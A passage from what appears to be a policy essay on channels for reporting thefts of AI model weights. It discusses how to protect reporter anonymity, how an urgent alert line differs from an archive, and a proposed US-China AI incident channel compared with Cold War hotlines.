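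Members can also narrow down who filed a report by talking to one another. If C, D, E and F each tell B that the report was not theirs, only A remains. A could lie, but if it declines to answer, the others will conclude that it filed the report.

A channel could try to hide the victim by delaying reports, making the categories broader or withholding small numbers. Each method has a cost:

| Method | What it hides | What readers lose |
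|---|---|---|
| Delay | The link between the report and visible events, such as a company-wide password reset | Time to check their own systems |
| Broad categories | Which company fits the description, or whether the incident was a theft at all | The ability to judge how dangerous the loss is |
| Minimum counts | Single incidents | Nearly all the statistics, if thefts are rare |

Delaying a report hides who filed it only if other reports arrive in the meantime. Holding A's report until September would stop B from connecting it with the day in June when everyone at A had to change their passwords. But if no other developer reports a theft that summer, B still has only five candidates for the source in September and has gone three months with a compromised tool.

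Broad categories can hide a theft among lesser incidents. If the six developers file 30 reports a year about attempted break-ins, exposed files and thefts, and the form calls them all "security incidents", nobody can pick out the theft or respond to it. A government told of 30 security incidents would not know whether criminals have a dangerous model.

Statistical agencies often withhold a count that is too small, because a reader could work out whom it describes. A channel might publish a yearly total only when it reaches three. Suppose that the six developers together discover one theft a year on average, and that the thefts occur independently. The probability of three or more in a given year is then

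1 − e⁻¹ × (1 + 1 + ½) ≈ 0.08

The channel would publish a figure in about one year out of twelve. In the other years readers would see only "fewer than three", so they could not tell a year with no thefts from one in which two companies had their best models stolen. More than half of all years would have one or two thefts.

Even then, the rule might not protect anyone, since all three thefts could be from the same company. Requiring three different victims would solve that, but half of the group would have to lose weights before the public heard about any theft. The channel would also have to avoid publishing running totals too often. If the total rises from four to five between March and June, anyone can see that there was one new theft.

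These measures make more sense for public statistics than for warnings between members. The public loses little if a figure comes out a year late, but other developers lose a lot because they need the information to secure their own networks. Inside the group, it would be more realistic to assume that everyone will identify the victim and to restrict how they may use the information. The Frontier Model Forum does this with its list of permitted uses, and the ITDB openly names the reporting state. A developer that could not accept its rivals knowing about a theft would probably not report it through either kind of channel.

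### An alert line and an archive

Copying a one-terabyte file over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about two and a quarter hours. If every holder of a leaked model passed it to one new person every three hours, a single copy would become 256 within a day. Real leaks will not spread so regularly, but reports that reach an archive after weeks of checking arrive too late to help limit copying on the first day.

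The IAEA's guidelines state that the ITDB is not an alert system or an emergency response tool, and refer urgent cases to the separate USIE website. A state can appoint the same official as contact for both systems. If it appoints two people from different organisations, the guidelines encourage them to stay in contact.

A channel for weights could copy this division:

| | Alert line | Archive |
|---|---|---|
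| Purpose | Stop copies from spreading and warn other targets | Find patterns and common weaknesses |
| When to report | Within hours, on reasonable suspicion | After the developer has established the main facts |
| Contents | Technical signs of the attack, a way to recognise the file, a person to call | Parts 1 and 2 of the form |
| Recipients | Duty staff at other developers, hosting companies, file-sharing sites and police | Security officials and analysts |
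| If the report proves wrong | Withdraw the alert | Correct the record |

The alert line would need people on duty at night and at weekends so that alerts are read promptly. A company would not need to explain how the theft happened when it sends an alert. That would ease the Frontier Model Forum's concern that short deadlines force companies to guess at causes. It is also close to Arnold and Llerena's idea of a simple notice followed by a full report.

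In the hypothetical case, A would have used the alert line on 3 June, before it knew whether anyone had copied the files. If A had then found from its logs that nothing had left the network, it would have withdrawn the alert, and the other developers would have wasted a few hours. People would start to ignore the line if too many alerts were false, so the members might review each year how many were real.

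The simplest way to identify a leaked file in an alert is by its hash, but the hash also lets a would-be buyer confirm that a stolen file is genuine. A developer should therefore send the hash to companies that can search their own servers, not post it publicly. This precaution no longer matters much once thousands of people have downloaded the model.

An alert is also less useful for removing copies when the thief is an intelligence agency, which may keep the weights on its own computers, where no hosting company will find them. Other developers still need to know quickly, since the same agency may be inside their networks. But the more people receive the alert, the more likely the agency is to learn that someone has noticed the theft.

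### The channel between the United States and China

If a channel for weight theft included rival states, a government receiving a report might have ordered the theft it described. Restricting Part 2 would not solve this. If a foreign intelligence service had been behind the theft from A, it would have learned from Part 1 on 3 June that A had discovered the intrusion. Its officers could then have moved the files and wiped the server before police reached it.

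The US and China, the two governments with most at stake, have nevertheless agreed to exchange warnings. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials at talks in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. The talks left out the contentious subject of chip exports (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

Five days later the White House announced that the countries would establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. China's State Council confirmed the agreement in nearly identical words but wrote "AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what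 each side would tell the other.

There has been little visible progress since then. In early October, Bessent was still talking about a notification process he planned to propose. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November he described a direct line for warnings about serious incidents as already agreed. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff it, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

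Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen. Bessent said an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions was one of the trip's main achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) does not list the incident channel among the results. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

The proposed U.S.-China channel might cover some weight thefts. Bessent told Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, that the talks dealt with uncontrolled AI agents and with non-state actors who might use AI for cyber or biological attacks. After an earlier summit, he had also promised discussions on a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. A criminal gang with stolen frontier weights would fit both concerns, but a theft by either government would not, because the other government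 would be reporting the theft to the thief.

### Allies only, or both powers?

Allies could share far more in a club of their own than in a channel that includes rivals. They could exchange Part 2 as well as Part 1, and their police could investigate together. The EU's AI Act already allows for such exchanges. Arnold and Llerena also mention Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that researches what models can do, as a trusted source of expertise for American officials.

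However, a club cannot seize a server in a non-member country. Excluding rivals would reduce the risk that a thief reads the reports but would not remove it, because allies also spy on each other. A small club also makes anonymity even harder. If a report about a frontier model evidently came from the American government, readers could narrow the victim down to a handful of companies.

The club would also learn nothing from Chinese developers about thefts of their models. This may be a small loss at present, because nobody needs to steal weights that are free to download, and Bessent described Chinese open models as 80 or 90 per cent as powerful as American ones and available anywhere in the world. But Chinese companies may also have stronger, unreleased models that a gang could steal.

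The best reason to include both the United States and China is that thieves can take advantage of poor cooperation between them. If a gang stores American weights in China, only the Chinese police can seize them, and they are more likely to help if the two countries have already agreed how to request it. A channel could also prevent misunderstandings. Christopher LaRoche, in an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that EconoTimes summarises, argues that without shared criteria one government could mistake a technical event for an attack. For example, American officials who found stolen weights on a server in Shanghai might assume that the Chinese state had taken them. Asking China directly could correct that mistake if the officials had some way to check the answer.

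The Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow is the usual precedent. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a messenger carried the Soviet embassy's urgent telegrams to the telegraph office, and the ambassador could only hope that the messenger would not stop on the way. The two governments agreed on a direct link the next year. According to Lawfare, their leaders later used it in several crises, including the Six-Day War.

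China's record with such links is less encouraging. The country has agreed to several crisis channels with the United States but rarely uses them in a crisis, according to an article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine. In February 2023, during a dispute over a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China did not answer an American call on a crisis line.

An expert interviewed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK China* (2024) is more hopeful. He says China prefers private, bilateral channels for substantive messages and uses multilateral forums mainly for publicity. If he is right, Beijing would share more over a direct line between the two capitals than through a database modeled on the ITDB.

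The two arrangements could exist side by side. Allies would exchange full reports with each other, but only short alerts about public leaks and thefts by criminals with Beijing. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, similarly said in EconoTimes that cooperation might begin with limited technical information that isn't sensitive. The hash of a model already circulating online would qualify, since it helps a hosting company find copies without revealing how the thieves got in.

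This division depends on knowing who the thief is, but an alert is most useful before anyone knows that. On 3 June, Developer A knew that a password had been stolen but had no suspects. If its government had alerted Beijing that day, it might have warned the thief. Waiting until 24 June, when the evidence pointed to a criminal group, would have given the group three more weeks to sell the weights.
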